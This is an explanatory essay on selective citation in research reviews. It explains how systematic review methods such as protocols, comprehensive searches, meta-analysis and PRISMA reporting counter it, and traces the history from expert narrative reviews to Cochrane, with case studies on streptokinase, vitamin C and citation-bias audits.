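# Systematic review methods as a remedy for selective citation

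## Selective citation and the steps of a systematic review

A systematic review is a study of other studies. Reviewers set a precise question, decide in advance which studies count as relevant, search for all of them, judge how trustworthy each one is, and combine the results by openly stated rules. The method developed in medicine, where it now informs treatment guidelines, drug licensing and insurance coverage, and researchers in education, social policy and environmental science have adopted it too. An alternative is the narrative review, in which an expert summarises a field without stating how they found and chose the studies. Critics have attacked this form since the 1970s. Both kinds of review use primary studies, in which researchers collect their own data.

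An invented example shows the problem that the rules address. Suppose that researchers have run 20 trials of a migraine drug, which beat a placebo in 8 of them and did not in the other 12. A specialist who prescribes the drug writes a review article and cites 6 trials, 5 of them favourable. Every citation is accurate, so a reader who looks up all six will find nothing wrong, but she will believe that about 83% of the trials favour the drug when the true share is 40%. If the specialist had picked six of the 20 trials at random, the chance of getting five or more favourable ones would have been less than 2%.

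Selective citation, also known as citation bias, occurs when an author cites studies because their results agree with his view and leaves out those that do not. It need not be dishonest, since he may have cited only the trials he remembered. *Systematic reviews* (1997), an early account of the method for doctors, points out that reviewing is as open to bias as any other kind of research.

### Misquotation and publication bias

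Selective citation can look like misquotation, which means misstating what a source found. Anyone can catch a misquotation by checking the source. Checking the sources the specialist cited would not reveal his selective citation, because the evidence against him is in the 14 trials he did not mention.

Publication bias is the tendency of studies with favourable results to be published more often than the rest. If 7 of the 12 unfavourable migraine trials had never been published, even someone who read every published paper would count 8 successes in 13 trials. Sterne, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing reporting biases*, define publication bias and citation bias in almost the same words, as publishing or citing findings "depending on the nature and direction of the results". Researchers, sponsors and editors decide what gets published, and the reviewer later decides what to cite.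 Across five groups of trials that researchers had followed up, the odds of publication were about four times as high for statistically significant results as for other results. Sterne and colleagues also describe a trial from 1980 in which more heart-attack patients died on an anti-arrhythmic drug than without it. The investigators attributed the difference to chance and did not publish the trial, so doctors learned of the danger later than they could have.

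Systematic review methods target selective citation. They also help catch misquotation, because a second person checks the figures, but they only partly address publication bias. Reviewers can search registers and unpublished documents, but Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, warn that a review of completed studies is still likely to rest on a biased subset of all those conducted. They suggest, where possible, including only studies that were registered before anyone knew the results. Reviewers can then at least count what is missing, though they may be left with a few small studies.

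### Question and protocol

Most review authors in medicine know the handbook of Cochrane, a not-for-profit network founded in 1993 whose members write and publish systematic reviews of health care. The handbook's chapter on planning, *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), recommends framing a question about a treatment by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). "Does the drug help migraine?" might become "In adults with frequent migraine, does the drug reduce the number of attacks over three months, compared with a placebo?" With the vaguer question, if the favourable trials happened to enrol mostly women with severe attacks, the specialist could decide afterwards that such women had been his subject all along. Fixing a precise question at the start prevents him from changing the topic to suit the results.

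The authors next write the protocol, a plan for the review that they fix before selecting any studies. It contains the inclusion criteria, which determine which studies count as relevant, and describes how the authors will search for, appraise and combine studies. They can enter the protocol in PROSPERO, an international register of systematic reviews, so that others can later compare it with the finished article. By fixing the criteria first, the authors give up the freedom to choose them after seeing which studies each would include.

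The protocol has an obvious weakness. Because a review covers trials that have already been done, an expert may know most of the 20 before he writes the protocol. He could then set a minimum dose that happens to exclude the largest unfavourable trial. Some methodologists have therefore argued for keeping subject experts off review teams. Lasserson and colleagues disagree, because experts understand the condition and how doctors use the treatment. They recommend mixing experts with methodologists who have no stake in the topic. That seems right, although it depends a good deal on the methodologists' willingness to argue.

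### Search and screening

No single database holds every study, so review authors search several, along with trial registers and other sources of unpublished work. According to Lasserson and colleagues, Cochrane requires its authors to plan the search in advance and not to restrict it by language or publication status. The specialist worked from memory and from the papers in his office. A planned search would not let him stop looking once he had enough studies that suited him.

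Two fractions describe how well a search performs:

recall = relevant studies found ÷ all relevant studies that exist

precision = relevant studies found ÷ all records found

Suppose a broad search for the 20 migraine trials returns 500 records, 18 of which each describe a different trial. Recall is 18/20, or 90%, and precision is 18/500, or 3.6%. A narrower search returns 40 records that include 12 of the trials, so recall falls to 60% and precision rises to 30%. Improving one usually lowers the other. Recall comes first in a systematic review, and Cochrane tells its authors to maximise it (under its other name, sensitivity) "whilst striving for reasonable precision", which leaves reviewers with a great deal to read.

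The specialist's precision is perfect, because all six of his citations are relevant, but his recall is only 30%. Checking the citations one by one tests precision but not recall. Measuring recall requires knowing how many relevant studies exist. In a real case nobody knows this for certain, so searchers estimate recall by checking how many studies from a known relevant set their search retrieves. Low recall does the most harm when the missed studies have different results from those found. If the misses are unrelated to the results, the review loses data but is not biased.

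The same reasoning applies to AI answers, which are written by a language model and usually cite sources that the model has retrieved. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* describes products such as Elicit and SciSpace, which respond to a question with a summary of the research and its sources. Readers can't determine the coverage of such an answer, meaning the share of the relevant evidence it takes into account, by following its links.

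Screening means checking the records from the search against the inclusion criteria. Typically two or three people independently read the titles and abstracts, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and then the full text of the promising papers. They settle their disagreements afterwards. Lasserson and colleagues justify the second person chiefly as a guard against error, and Cochrane does not publish reviews by a single author. The arrangement also prevents a reviewer from quietly dropping a study, because anyone who wants to exclude a trial must name a criterion it fails, and the criteria don't include whether the drug worked.

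### Extraction, appraisal and pooling

The reviewers now copy the data from each study onto a form designed beforehand. A migraine trial may report attacks, pain scores and days off work, each at several dates, so a determined reader can find an encouraging number in most failed trials. *Defining the criteria for including studies* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2023) therefore tells review authors to keep the critical and important outcomes few and to include harms as well as benefits. Extracting data by a fixed list stops reviewers from picking the most favorable result from each paper.

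A systematic review also prevents trials from being counted twice. Sterne and colleagues cite a study of 244 reports on trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, 44 of which largely repeated an earlier article. Significant results are more likely to be published more than once, so a reviewer who counts papers instead of trials will tend to overestimate the benefit.

Risk of bias is a judgement of how likely a study's design or conduct is to have distorted its result. Reviewers ask, for example, how the researchers allocated patients to groups and whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting. People judge methods more kindly when they like the outcome, so reviewers apply the same written criteria to every trial to avoid excusing a flaw in one and condemning it in another. In one experiment that Sterne and colleagues describe, journal editors sent out two versions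 of a fabricated manuscript, one with a positive result and one that found no difference. Of the peer reviewers, 97.3% recommended publishing the positive version and 80.0% the other.

Many reviews then pool the results in a meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies into one estimate. Two simple ways of doing this fail. Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis* warns that adding up all the patients as if they came from one big trial breaks the randomisation, since the treated and untreated groups no longer match, while a plain average gives a tiny trial the same say as a huge one. The standard answer, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, set it out, is a weighted average:

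pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ ÷ SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ SEᵢ²)

Here Yᵢ is the effect that study i found and SEᵢ is its standard error, which measures how far chance could have thrown that result off. Each study's weight is one divided by its variance, the square of its standard error. The average is the sum of the results, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. A large trial has a small standard error, so it has more influence on the average.

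A review might pool three migraine trials. Trial A found that the drug prevented 4 attacks (standard error 2), trial B found 1 (standard error 1), and trial C, much the largest, found 0 (standard error 0.5). The inverse-variance weights are 0.25, 1 and 4, so the pooled estimate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5.25, or about 0.4 attacks, compared with a plain average of 1.7. The formula stops reviewers from weighting studies by impression, but it doesn't protect against omission. Without trial C, the same arithmetic gives 1.6 attacks, about four times as many.

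The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that all the trials measure the same underlying effect. In a random-effects analysis, the true effect may vary between trials, and the analyst adds the between-trial variance to each study's own variance before calculating the weights. With a between-trial variance of 1, the estimate for A, B and C rises to about 0.9, because the largest trial no longer dominates. Neither model is always correct, so Lasserson and colleagues want authors to choose between them in the protocol.

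### Certainty rating and report

A pooled estimate can look more reliable than the studies behind it, so reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how much confidence the whole body of studies deserves. Most use GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. They lower the rating if, for instance, the trials have a high risk of bias or contradict one another, or if the estimate is imprecise. This limits how freely they can describe the strength of the evidence, whereas the specialist could call his six trials "strong evidence" without stating a standard.

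The last step is the report. PRISMA is a checklist of 27 items that a published review should disclose. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) asks for the full search strategy in every database, the number of people who screened each record, the studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded (with the reasons), and any amendments to the protocol. An author who complies cannot stay silent about how he worked. The checklist covers reporting only, so a team could satisfy the search item by fully describing a poor search. Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade the quality of a review.

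The New Republic puts a typical medical review at 10 to 14 months, but in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane handbook, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) write that a full review often takes more than two years after the protocol is published. Because new studies come out in the meantime, some teams produce a living systematic review, repeating the search and updating it continually.

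### How researchers test the method

No single experiment can settle whether these steps reduce bias in practice. The ideal test would assign the same questions at random to systematic and narrative reviewers and compare their conclusions with the right answers. But nobody knows the right answer to most questions, and the experiment would be very expensive because each review takes a year or more.

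Researchers have therefore tested the parts of the method separately. Cumpston and colleagues list randomised experiments, observational comparisons and descriptive counts among the evidence behind Cochrane's methods. Some researchers compare an article's citations with all the trials available when it was written, which can show selective citation but not the motive for it. Audits of searching and screening measure recall against a set of known studies. Comparing protocols with the published reviews reveals undeclared changes, but not choices that were already slanted in the protocol.

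Other studies examine the judgements that reviewers still have to make. Some reanalyse the same data under different defensible choices to see how much the result changes. Others have two people rate the same studies and count how often they agree, though two raters can agree and both be wrong. The closest thing to a right answer comes from outside the review, from drug regulators' files or from a later large trial or replication. Such benchmarks exist only for some questions, and a large trial can have its own faults.

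## The case against expert reviews, 1970s to 1990s

Social scientists in the United States ran into trouble with expert reviews before doctors did, because they had more studies than anyone could keep track of. *A Brief History of Research Synthesis* (Chalmers, Hedges and Cooper, 2002) reports that by the mid-1970s reviewers faced 345 studies of how one person's expectations affect another's behaviour, 725 estimates of the link between class size and achievement, and 833 tests of whether psychotherapy works. An expert who went through that many studies one at a time, praising some and faulting others, could reach almost any conclusion, and experts who had read the same studies often disagreed.

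### Vote counting and effect sizes

The simplest alternative to expert judgment was vote counting, which Thacker (1988) explained to doctors in *Meta-analysis*. The reviewer sorts the studies into three groups (significant results in one direction, significant results in the other, and no significant difference) and accepts the finding of the largest group. The method ignores how many people each study included and how large an effect it found. Suppose that a drug works, but that every trial of it is so small that it has only a 30% chance of producing a significant result. A reviewer who counts the votes of 10 such trials will wrongly conclude about 85% of the time that the drug does nothing. Adding more such trials makes this error more likely, and with 50 its probability exceeds 99%.

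Richard Light and Paul Smith proposed an alternative in the *Harvard Educational Review* in 1971. They wanted reviewers to compare natural groups such as classrooms or neighbourhoods, ask why the results differed between them, and combine the data if they could explain the differences. Gene Glass, another American social scientist, gave the statistical combination of results its name, meta-analysis, in 1976. One obstacle was that researchers measure the same thing in different units. One psychotherapy study might score anxiety out of 100 and the next might count panic attacks. Glass and his colleagues therefore converted each result into an effect size:

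effect size = (mean of the treated group − mean of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the control group

If treated patients score 10 points better on a scale where untreated patients have a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 10/20, or 0.5. If the therapy in another study prevents one panic attack a month and the standard deviation is 2, the effect size is again 0.5, and a reviewer can average the two. Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass applied this method to psychotherapy studies in 1977. The psychologist Hans Eysenck dismissed it as "mega-silliness".

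Statistical methods for combining results existed before Glass. Chalmers and colleagues point out that methods for reducing the effect of chance on a result came well before methods for reducing bias. Nineteenth-century astronomers had ways to combine observations. The statistician Karl Pearson averaged 11 sets of results on a typhoid vaccine in 1904, and Ronald Fisher published a way of combining p-values in 1932. Bias in reviews began to receive proper attention only in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

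The early methods therefore did not address a reviewer's choice of studies. Pearson suspected a related problem, that the soldiers who volunteered for the vaccine had been at lower risk of typhoid to begin with, which averaging could not correct. O'Rourke (2006) reports in the James Lind Library's *An historical perspective on meta-analysis* that Pearson proposed an experiment in which doctors would inoculate every second volunteer.

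Social scientists were also the first to examine reviews as pieces of research. Gregg Jackson read 36 review articles from prestigious social science journals and concluded in 1980 that reviewers had given little thought to their methods. Two years later Harris Cooper divided a review into five stages, from formulating the problem to publishing the results, and argued that bias could enter a review much as it enters a primary study. Systematic reviewers still follow roughly the same stages.

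### Mulrow's audit of fifty reviews

Medical editors in these years judged a review largely by who had written it. In *The move toward setting scientific standards for the content of medical review articles*, Huth (2008), who edited *Annals of Internal Medicine* from 1971 to 1990, recalls a case from his earlier time as its associate editor. The journal asked a famous specialist to assess a review of studies of blood flow in the brain. He replied, "Don't bother with considering that review; I have never heard of the author." The journal sent the article back. A more eminent journal then published it, and other researchers cited it widely.

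Cynthia Mulrow, a young doctor in San Antonio, had heard experts lecture dogmatically in hospitals and suspected that much of what they said was opinion. She looked for literature on how to review research and found most of it in the social sciences. She drew up eight criteria from a list of ten questions in a book by Light and David Pillemer. A review met all eight if its author stated a purpose, explained how he had found the studies, chosen among them and judged their validity, combined the findings both in words and in numbers, reached a clear conclusion, and suggested what research should come next.

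In *The medical review article*, Mulrow (1987) applied these criteria to 50 reviews published in four major medical journals between June 1985 and June 1986. Forty reviews included a clear statement of purpose and 37 a clear conclusion. Forty-three combined the findings in words and three in numbers, and 21 mentioned future research. Only one had clearly specified methods of identifying, selecting and validating the evidence. No review met more than six of the eight criteria, and 17 met three.

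Huth at first rejected the paper. Writing about it 21 years later, he could not remember why, but he admitted that he had put too much faith in experts. He had already accepted in his 1987 editorial that editors shared the blame.

Mulrow counted only the methods that reviews reported. Some of the 49 may have been based on careful searches that they did not describe, and a review with no stated method can still reach the right conclusion. She showed that readers could not tell a careful review from a careless one, but not that the reviews were wrong.

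Andrew Oxman had come to the same subject from general practice in a remote community. He relied on reviews there, and when they conflicted, he went by the prestige of the author or the journal. For his master's thesis he surveyed the editors of medical journals. Most said they relied on experts, and only one required authors to use scientific methods and report them. That editor added, "As a result, we publish very few review articles." *Medicine's methodological debt to the social sciences* (Guyatt and Oxman, 2009), an interview between Oxman and his supervisor, Gordon Guyatt, describes the survey.

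The thesis led to *Guidelines for reading literature reviews* (Oxman and Guyatt, 1988), which was written for people who read reviews, whereas Mulrow had graded the work of those who write them. It advises doctors to ask whether the reviewers defined their question, searched comprehensively, chose and assessed the primary studies soundly, and combined the results and drew conclusions appropriately. Doctors can look for the answers in the article itself and set the review aside if they are missing.

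*The medical review article revisited* (McAlister, Clark and colleagues, 1999), which Mulrow co-wrote, assessed all 158 clinical reviews that six general medical journals had published in 1996. Two met all ten of its criteria, and the median review met one. Fewer than a quarter described how their authors had found, evaluated or combined the evidence. Of the 111 reviews that recommended treatments, only 45% cited randomised trials in support, 48% estimated the size of the benefits and 34% estimated the size of the harms. The criteria and journals differed from those of the 1987 audit, so the two audits cannot show whether reviews had got better or worse, but they suggest that nine years of published advice had not reached most authors.

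### Streptokinase and cumulative meta-analysis

Thomas Chalmers (not Iain Chalmers, co-author of *A Brief History*) and Frederick Mosteller ran a small group at the Harvard School of Public Health that tested whether expert reviews had misled doctors about treating heart attacks. For *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations* (1992), Antman, Lau and colleagues collected review articles and textbook chapters from about 30 years. Two of the team recorded what each expert had advised. They then compared this advice with what the pooled trials could have shown at the same date.

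To work out what the trials could have shown, they used cumulative meta-analysis, which Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, set out in a companion paper. Myocardial infarction is the medical name for a heart attack. The procedure is an ordinary meta-analysis that the analyst repeats many times:

1. List the trials of a treatment in the order in which they were published.
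2. Calculate the result of the first trial as an odds ratio, meaning the odds of dying with the treatment divided by the odds of dying without it. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.
3. Add the second trial and pool the two, giving the larger trial more weight. Add the third and pool again, and carry on to the end of the list.
4. After each addition, write down the pooled ratio and its 95% confidence interval. The first date at which the whole interval lies below 1 is the date at which a reviewer with all the trials could have declared the treatment effective.

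Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is the best-known example. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase after a heart attack. By 1973 they had finished eight, with 2,432 patients, and the pooled odds ratio for death was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.92, which implies a p-value just under 0.01. If 15 in every 100 untreated patients die, a ratio of 0.74 means that between 11 and 12 in every 100 treated patients do.

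After 1973, researchers ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients. These hardly changed the estimated effect of streptokinase and mostly narrowed its confidence interval. The final number of patients was about 15 times the 1973 total, and because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, the interval should have become roughly four times narrower. Many of the 34,542 patients received no streptokinase. Readers can repeat the calculation with the trial data and code that Viechtbauer put online in *dat.lau1992*.

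Expert recommendations, meanwhile, differed from the trial evidence. The figures come from Rennie and Chalmers (2009), in a James Lind Library commentary on the Harvard paper. The trials could have proved the effectiveness of clot-dissolving drugs 13 years before more than half of the experts recommended them, even for particular groups of patients. Seven years after the pooled trials had put the fall in deaths at about 20%, with a p-value below 0.001, 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years. Several experts also went on recommending treatments that did nothing for survival or might have harmed it, although the pooled trials of one group of anti-arrhythmic drugs showed that more patients died with them than without.

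### Overload, caution or bias

The James Lind Library's editors go further than the evidence when they introduce the work of Antman and colleagues as proof that patients "had died avoidably because textbooks had not reviewed reliable research evidence systematically". The delay is well documented, but the Harvard team did not measure how many deaths followed from it, and they studied only one disease. They were also testing the experts against a method they had helped to develop.

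Their own explanation was that finding and analysing all the trials in a field had become so difficult and specialised that experts needed better databases and new statistical techniques. This fits much of what they found. A textbook author who last searched the journals properly in 1970 would be late to recommend streptokinase and would keep recommending an anti-arrhythmic drug.

Overload does not fully explain why expert reviews lagged behind the evidence. In 1980 Richard Peto published a meta-analysis of the aspirin trials as an anonymous editorial in the *Lancet*, so reviewers no longer had to find and pool the trials themselves. It was another six years before more than half of the reviewers recommended antiplatelet drugs for routine use. Similarly, the 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* described the benefits of clot-dissolving drugs as unproven, five years after a published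 review had found that the drugs saved lives.

Some experts may have been cautious. The eight early streptokinase trials had about 300 patients each on average, and a careful doctor could have known all eight trials and still wanted a large one before giving a drug that can cause bleeding. Cumulative meta-analysis also raises the risk of a false positive, because it repeats the test as trials are added. Someone who tests a useless drug ten times at even intervals as the data accumulate, at the usual 5% level, will get at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

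Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, accept the streptokinase example, noting that the fall in deaths was highly significant by 1977, after 15 trials. But they cite it in an article about another heart-attack treatment, which disappointed after a meta-analysis had favoured it. In 1977 nobody could be sure whether streptokinase would also disappoint. Caution about it seems to have been justified in 1973 but hard to defend by the mid-1980s.

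Experts may also be biased. Thacker describes an experiment in which 75 journal referees read reports with identical methods and judged them more harshly when the results went against the referees' own theory. Textbook writers presumably have the same bias. But the Harvard team recorded what each expert advised and not which trials the expert had read, cited or passed over, so its data cannot distinguish an expert who ignored unwelcome trials from one who had never heard of them. Telling them apart requires checking whether the omitted and cited studies have different results, which other researchers have since done with statistical tests.

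### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

In 1994 the Dutch epidemiologist Paul Knipschild used Linus Pauling as an example of how an expert can seem to prove a theory by quoting the literature selectively. Pauling, who had won Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace, had argued in popular books that large doses of vitamin C prevent and relieve colds and help people live longer. Knipschild and his colleagues had searched for all the trials. One or two strongly suggested that vitamin C could prevent colds, but far more found no benefit.

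Pauling also published two papers in 1971 that were, as Hemilä (2012) notes in *Meta-analyses on vitamin C and the common cold*, among the first meta-analyses in medicine. He combined the p-values of four placebo-controlled trials by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by minus two, and compares the result with a known distribution. Four trials that each have a nonsignificant p-value of 0.10 give a combined p-value of about 0.02. Pauling's combined p-value for the total burden of colds was 0.000022. Fisher's method measures how hard it is to attribute all the results to chance, not how much the vitamin helps.

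Thomas Chalmers, later of the Harvard group, published a rival analysis in 1975. He averaged eight trials and found that colds were only 0.11 days shorter in people taking vitamin C (standard error 0.24). The American Medical Association relied on this analysis in 1987 when it declared that there was no reliable evidence for large doses. But Chalmers had averaged the trials without weighting them, and the Finnish researcher Harri Hemilä found mistakes in Chalmers's data and calculations.

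*Vitamin C Can Shorten the Length of Stay in the ICU* (2019) gives the corrected figure as 0.93 days, with a standard error of 0.22. Part of that rise comes from counting only trials of at least one gram a day. This rule is reasonable if the question is about high doses, but somebody chose it after the results were known.

Hemilä argues that Pauling was partly right. By 1994 he had found 21 trials of regular doses of a gram or more, and in all of them people taking vitamin C had shorter or milder colds than those on placebo. If the vitamin did nothing, the chance of this would be 1 in 2^21, or about one in two million. The 2013 Cochrane review, which Hemilä co-wrote, found that regular supplements shortened colds by 7.7% in adults and 14.2% in children, as *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* (2022) reports. For an adult with a week-long cold, that is about half a day.

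Hemilä has argued this side for decades and is hardly neutral, but his claims and Knipschild's are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Knipschild was writing about whether vitamin C prevents colds, and Hemilä mostly about whether it shortens them. Knipschild's "far more found no benefit" is also a vote count, which can miss a small effect. An earlier review that Jos Kleijnen wrote with Knipschild contained no pooled estimate. Knipschild was right to object to Pauling's selection of studies, but the systematic search did not settle the question, because a thorough search does not ensure that results are pooled correctly.

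### The founding of Cochrane

In 1979 the British doctor Archie Cochrane criticised his profession for not having organised a critical summary, updated periodically, of all the relevant randomised trials in each specialty. Iain Chalmers and his colleagues produced one for pregnancy and childbirth. They prepared hundreds of reviews, published them in 1989 as a two-volume book of 1,500 pages, and added new trials electronically as they appeared. At McMaster University in Canada, Oxman and Guyatt turned a thesis into a course on reviewing, and Chalmers was one of its first students. Their teaching materials became the basis of the first Cochrane handbook.

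The UK Cochrane Centre opened at the end of 1992, a few months after the two Harvard papers, and its founders relied heavily on them. Iain Chalmers later cited the *Oxford Textbook* to a House of Lords committee as an example of the harm. *The Sunday Times* put the story on its front page in February 1995 under the headline "Hundreds killed by doctors relying on outdated manuals", and the textbook's editors defended themselves in the *Lancet*.

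Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Rennie handled the Harvard paper as an editor at *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and Huth, Oxman and Iain Chalmers were describing their own campaigns. Clarke (2018), also a participant, acknowledges that the winning side has, to some extent, written the history. Accounts from the textbook authors are harder to find.

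The Cochrane Collaboration began formally in 1993, with mostly volunteer reviewers who were meant to keep their reviews up to date. It launched its database of reviews in 1995, and social scientists founded a sister body, the Campbell Collaboration, a few years later.

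## Studies that compared citations with the trials available

A researcher can distinguish an expert who cites selectively from one who reads too little by listing every trial the expert could have cited and comparing the results of the cited trials with those of the whole list. Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish doctor, did this for his doctoral thesis. In *Citation bias* (2021), his history of the subject, he writes that this was probably the first demonstration of selective citation in a systematic review of health care trials.

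### Anti-inflammatory drugs and the sign test

Gøtzsche (1987), in *Reference bias in reports of drug trials*, used the 244 reports on anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis in which he found 44 repeats. In each report, he defined the "new" drug as the one that seemed to interest the authors most. He counted a trial as positive for a drug if its authors concluded that the drug worked better than the comparison drug, had milder side effects for the same benefit, or pleased more patients overall. He accepted these conclusions as stated, and he assumed that authors could have known of any trial published at least two years before their own report.

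In his example, a report on the drug ketoprofen cites three earlier ketoprofen trials, two of them positive, and leaves out two others that were not positive. The report has a positive selection of references because two-thirds of the cited trials are positive, compared with two-fifths of the available ones. The selection would have been negative if the cited trials had been less favourable than the available ones, and neutral if the proportions had matched. The migraine specialist's selection is also positive.

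Gøtzsche found 44 reports with a positive selection, 22 with a negative one and 10 with a neutral one. In another 35 reports selection could make no difference, because all the available trials had the same outcome. He then applied a sign test, which treats each report as the toss of a coin. If authors pay no attention to results when they choose references, positive and negative selections should be equally common, like heads and tails. The test leaves out the neutral reports and asks how often n tosses would produce at least k heads. It doubles the answer to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way:

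p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in n tosses. With 44 heads in 66 tosses, p is about 0.009.

The bias was strongest where authors had the most trials to choose from. Positive selections outnumbered negative ones by 23 to 7 among reports with eight or more trials available, but by only 5 to 4 among those with three or fewer. Some authors may have ignored trials whose control drugs were not sold in their country, so Gøtzsche repeated the analysis using only trials with the control drugs that appeared in the authors' own report and its references. The result was then weaker, with a split of 30 to 19. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. He attributes the weaker result to the smaller number of possible references, which is plausible. He also reports that most of the bias came from references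 to trials involving a single drug, indomethacin.

Positive and negative selections are also not quite equally likely when authors cite at random. Suppose an author picks 2 of the 20 migraine trials at random, and 8 of the 20 are favourable. If at least one of his 2 is favourable, his share of favourable references is above the true 40%, so he has a positive selection. This will happen about 65% of the time. With 66 such authors, one would expect about 43 positive selections and 23 negative ones, almost exactly what Gøtzsche found. The error can also run the other way, since if 12 of the 20 trials were favourable, the same author would have a positive selection only 35% of the time. How far it affects the 1987 result depends on how many trials each report cited and what share of the available ones were positive, so a split of two to one is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

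### House dust mites

Gøtzsche ended the 1987 paper by asking whether review articles had the same bias. Schmidt and Gøtzsche (2005) took up that question in *Of mites and men* by studying advice to people with asthma who are allergic to house dust mites. Doctors often tell these patients to control the mites with chemicals or by physical methods, such as washing bedding, vacuuming and using special mattress covers. A Cochrane review of 28 randomised trials had found that neither chemical nor physical methods improved symptoms, lung function or medication use. Schmidt and Gøtzsche used those 28 trials as their list of available trials.

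A Medline search found 70 narrative reviews, published between 1971 and 2002, that gave an opinion on these measures. Sixty-three (90%) recommended physical measures, and 30 recommended chemicals. Twenty-four cited no randomised trial. These often relied on uncontrolled studies of patients who improved after moving to the dry air of the high Alps, where mite levels fall much further than anyone has achieved in an ordinary home. The other 46 reviews cited 162 trials out of a possible 777 (21%).

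Of the reviews that recommended physical measures, 38 cited trials of them. Twenty-seven of these cited a positive selection of trials, 10 a neutral one and 1 a negative one. Another four reviews cited such trials but did not recommend physical measures, and all four had a negative selection. Reviewers who did not recommend the measures therefore also seem to have cited selectively, though four reviews are too few to establish this.

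The published p-value is 2 in 100 million, which does not match the counts printed beside it. For a split of 27 to 1, the formula gives 2 × (28 + 1) ÷ 2²⁸, or about 2 in 10 million. The published figure does fit the split across all 42 reviews, where the selection agreed with the author's view in 31 and disagreed in 1, giving a p-value of about 1.5 in 100 million. The abstract attaches the figure to 42 reviews, but Gøtzsche later repeated it for the 38.

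The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, and a chance of positive selection above 50% would affect it little. The median review that cited any trials cited two, so the chance may have been higher than 50%. But even at 65%, 27 or more positive selections out of 28 would occur only about once in 10,000 times. A more serious problem is that the reviewers may not have chosen independently. If they copied references from one another, the 27 positive selections may reflect far fewer than 27 separate decisions.

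Citations of the most cited trial suggest some copying of references. Of the 35 reviews with trial references that could have cited it, 22 did. The trial had seven children per group, and its outcome was a laboratory measure of how the airways reacted to histamine, not whether the children felt better. The part that produced the significant result was not blinded. The published p-value was below 0.05, but Schmidt and Gøtzsche got 0.07 when they repeated the test with data read off the published graph, and 0.15 when they compared the treated children with the placebo group instead. By September 2003 the trial had 209 citations in the Science Citation Index, more than any of the other 27.

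Gøtzsche was hardly a neutral judge of this literature. The paper discloses that he had co-written the Cochrane review that supplied the list of trials and the conclusion against which he judged the other reviews. He has since written that its findings were "unwelcome everywhere", including within Cochrane. Of the 12 narrative reviews that appeared at least two years after the Cochrane review, six cited it and only one of those accepted its conclusion. The other five raised objections, including that few of the trials had actually reduced the mites, that the methods were out of date, and that the treatments differed too much for a single statistical summary. Schmidt and Gøtzsche reply that the trials that did reduce the mites had much the same results as the rest.

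The reference counts do not depend on whether mattress covers work. Even if the covers worked, a reviewer who cited mostly favourable trials would still have misled readers about what the trials had found. The counts do depend on the list of trials, and a team with different inclusion criteria might have drawn up a different list. The best independent evidence on the treatment is a 2003 British trial of mattress, pillow and quilt covers in 732 patients. After a year, patients with the special covers and patients with placebo covers had the same average morning lung function. The trial's first author, Ashley Woodcock, had co-written one of the reviews that set the Cochrane findings aside.

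### How many earlier trials authors cite

Gøtzsche's two studies each covered one condition, while Robinson and Goodman (2011) covered many in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*. They used 227 meta-analyses published in 2004, each of which had already gathered the trials on one question, and checked how many of the earlier trials each trial report cited. The 1,523 reports dated from 1963 to 2004. The median report cited 21% of the trials published more than a year before it. This share is the recall of the reference list, and it is the same as in the dust mite reviews.

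The cited trials accounted for a median of only 24% of participants in earlier trials, so authors were not concentrating on the largest ones. Of the 1,101 reports with at least five trials to cite, 23% cited none and 23% cited one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many were available. Citing two trials covers 40% of the trials when there are five and 4% when there are 50.

Gøtzsche describes a 2005 study by Dean Fergusson and colleagues of trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. Fergusson's team found that the pooled estimate of its effect had settled by the 12th trial and that researchers kept running more trials anyway. Only 7 of the 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients, 28 times as many as the median trial.

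Robinson and Goodman did not compare the results of cited and uncited trials, so they measured omission but not whether it favoured particular results. They also could not see why authors left trials out, and they accept that some may have considered the missing trials when planning their own. Trial protocols offer a partial check on this. According to *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials*, 41% of published protocols cited a systematic review or a randomised trial that had informed the design.

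Some of the reasons for selective citation are innocent. *Citation amnesia*, in Science News, reports that when Robinson presented early results at a conference in 2009, a scientist in the audience said tight page limits had forced him to choose between explaining his data and citing related work. Robinson had also found that once one author had cited a trial, the odds that another would cite it doubled. *The problem of citation bias* (Nørgaard, Lie and Lund, 2023) lists reasons researchers have given in interviews, including knowing the author, knowing the journal, and seeing that a paper already has many citations. None of these requires a preference for favourable results, but if a favourable trial gets the first few citations, habits like these will multiply them.

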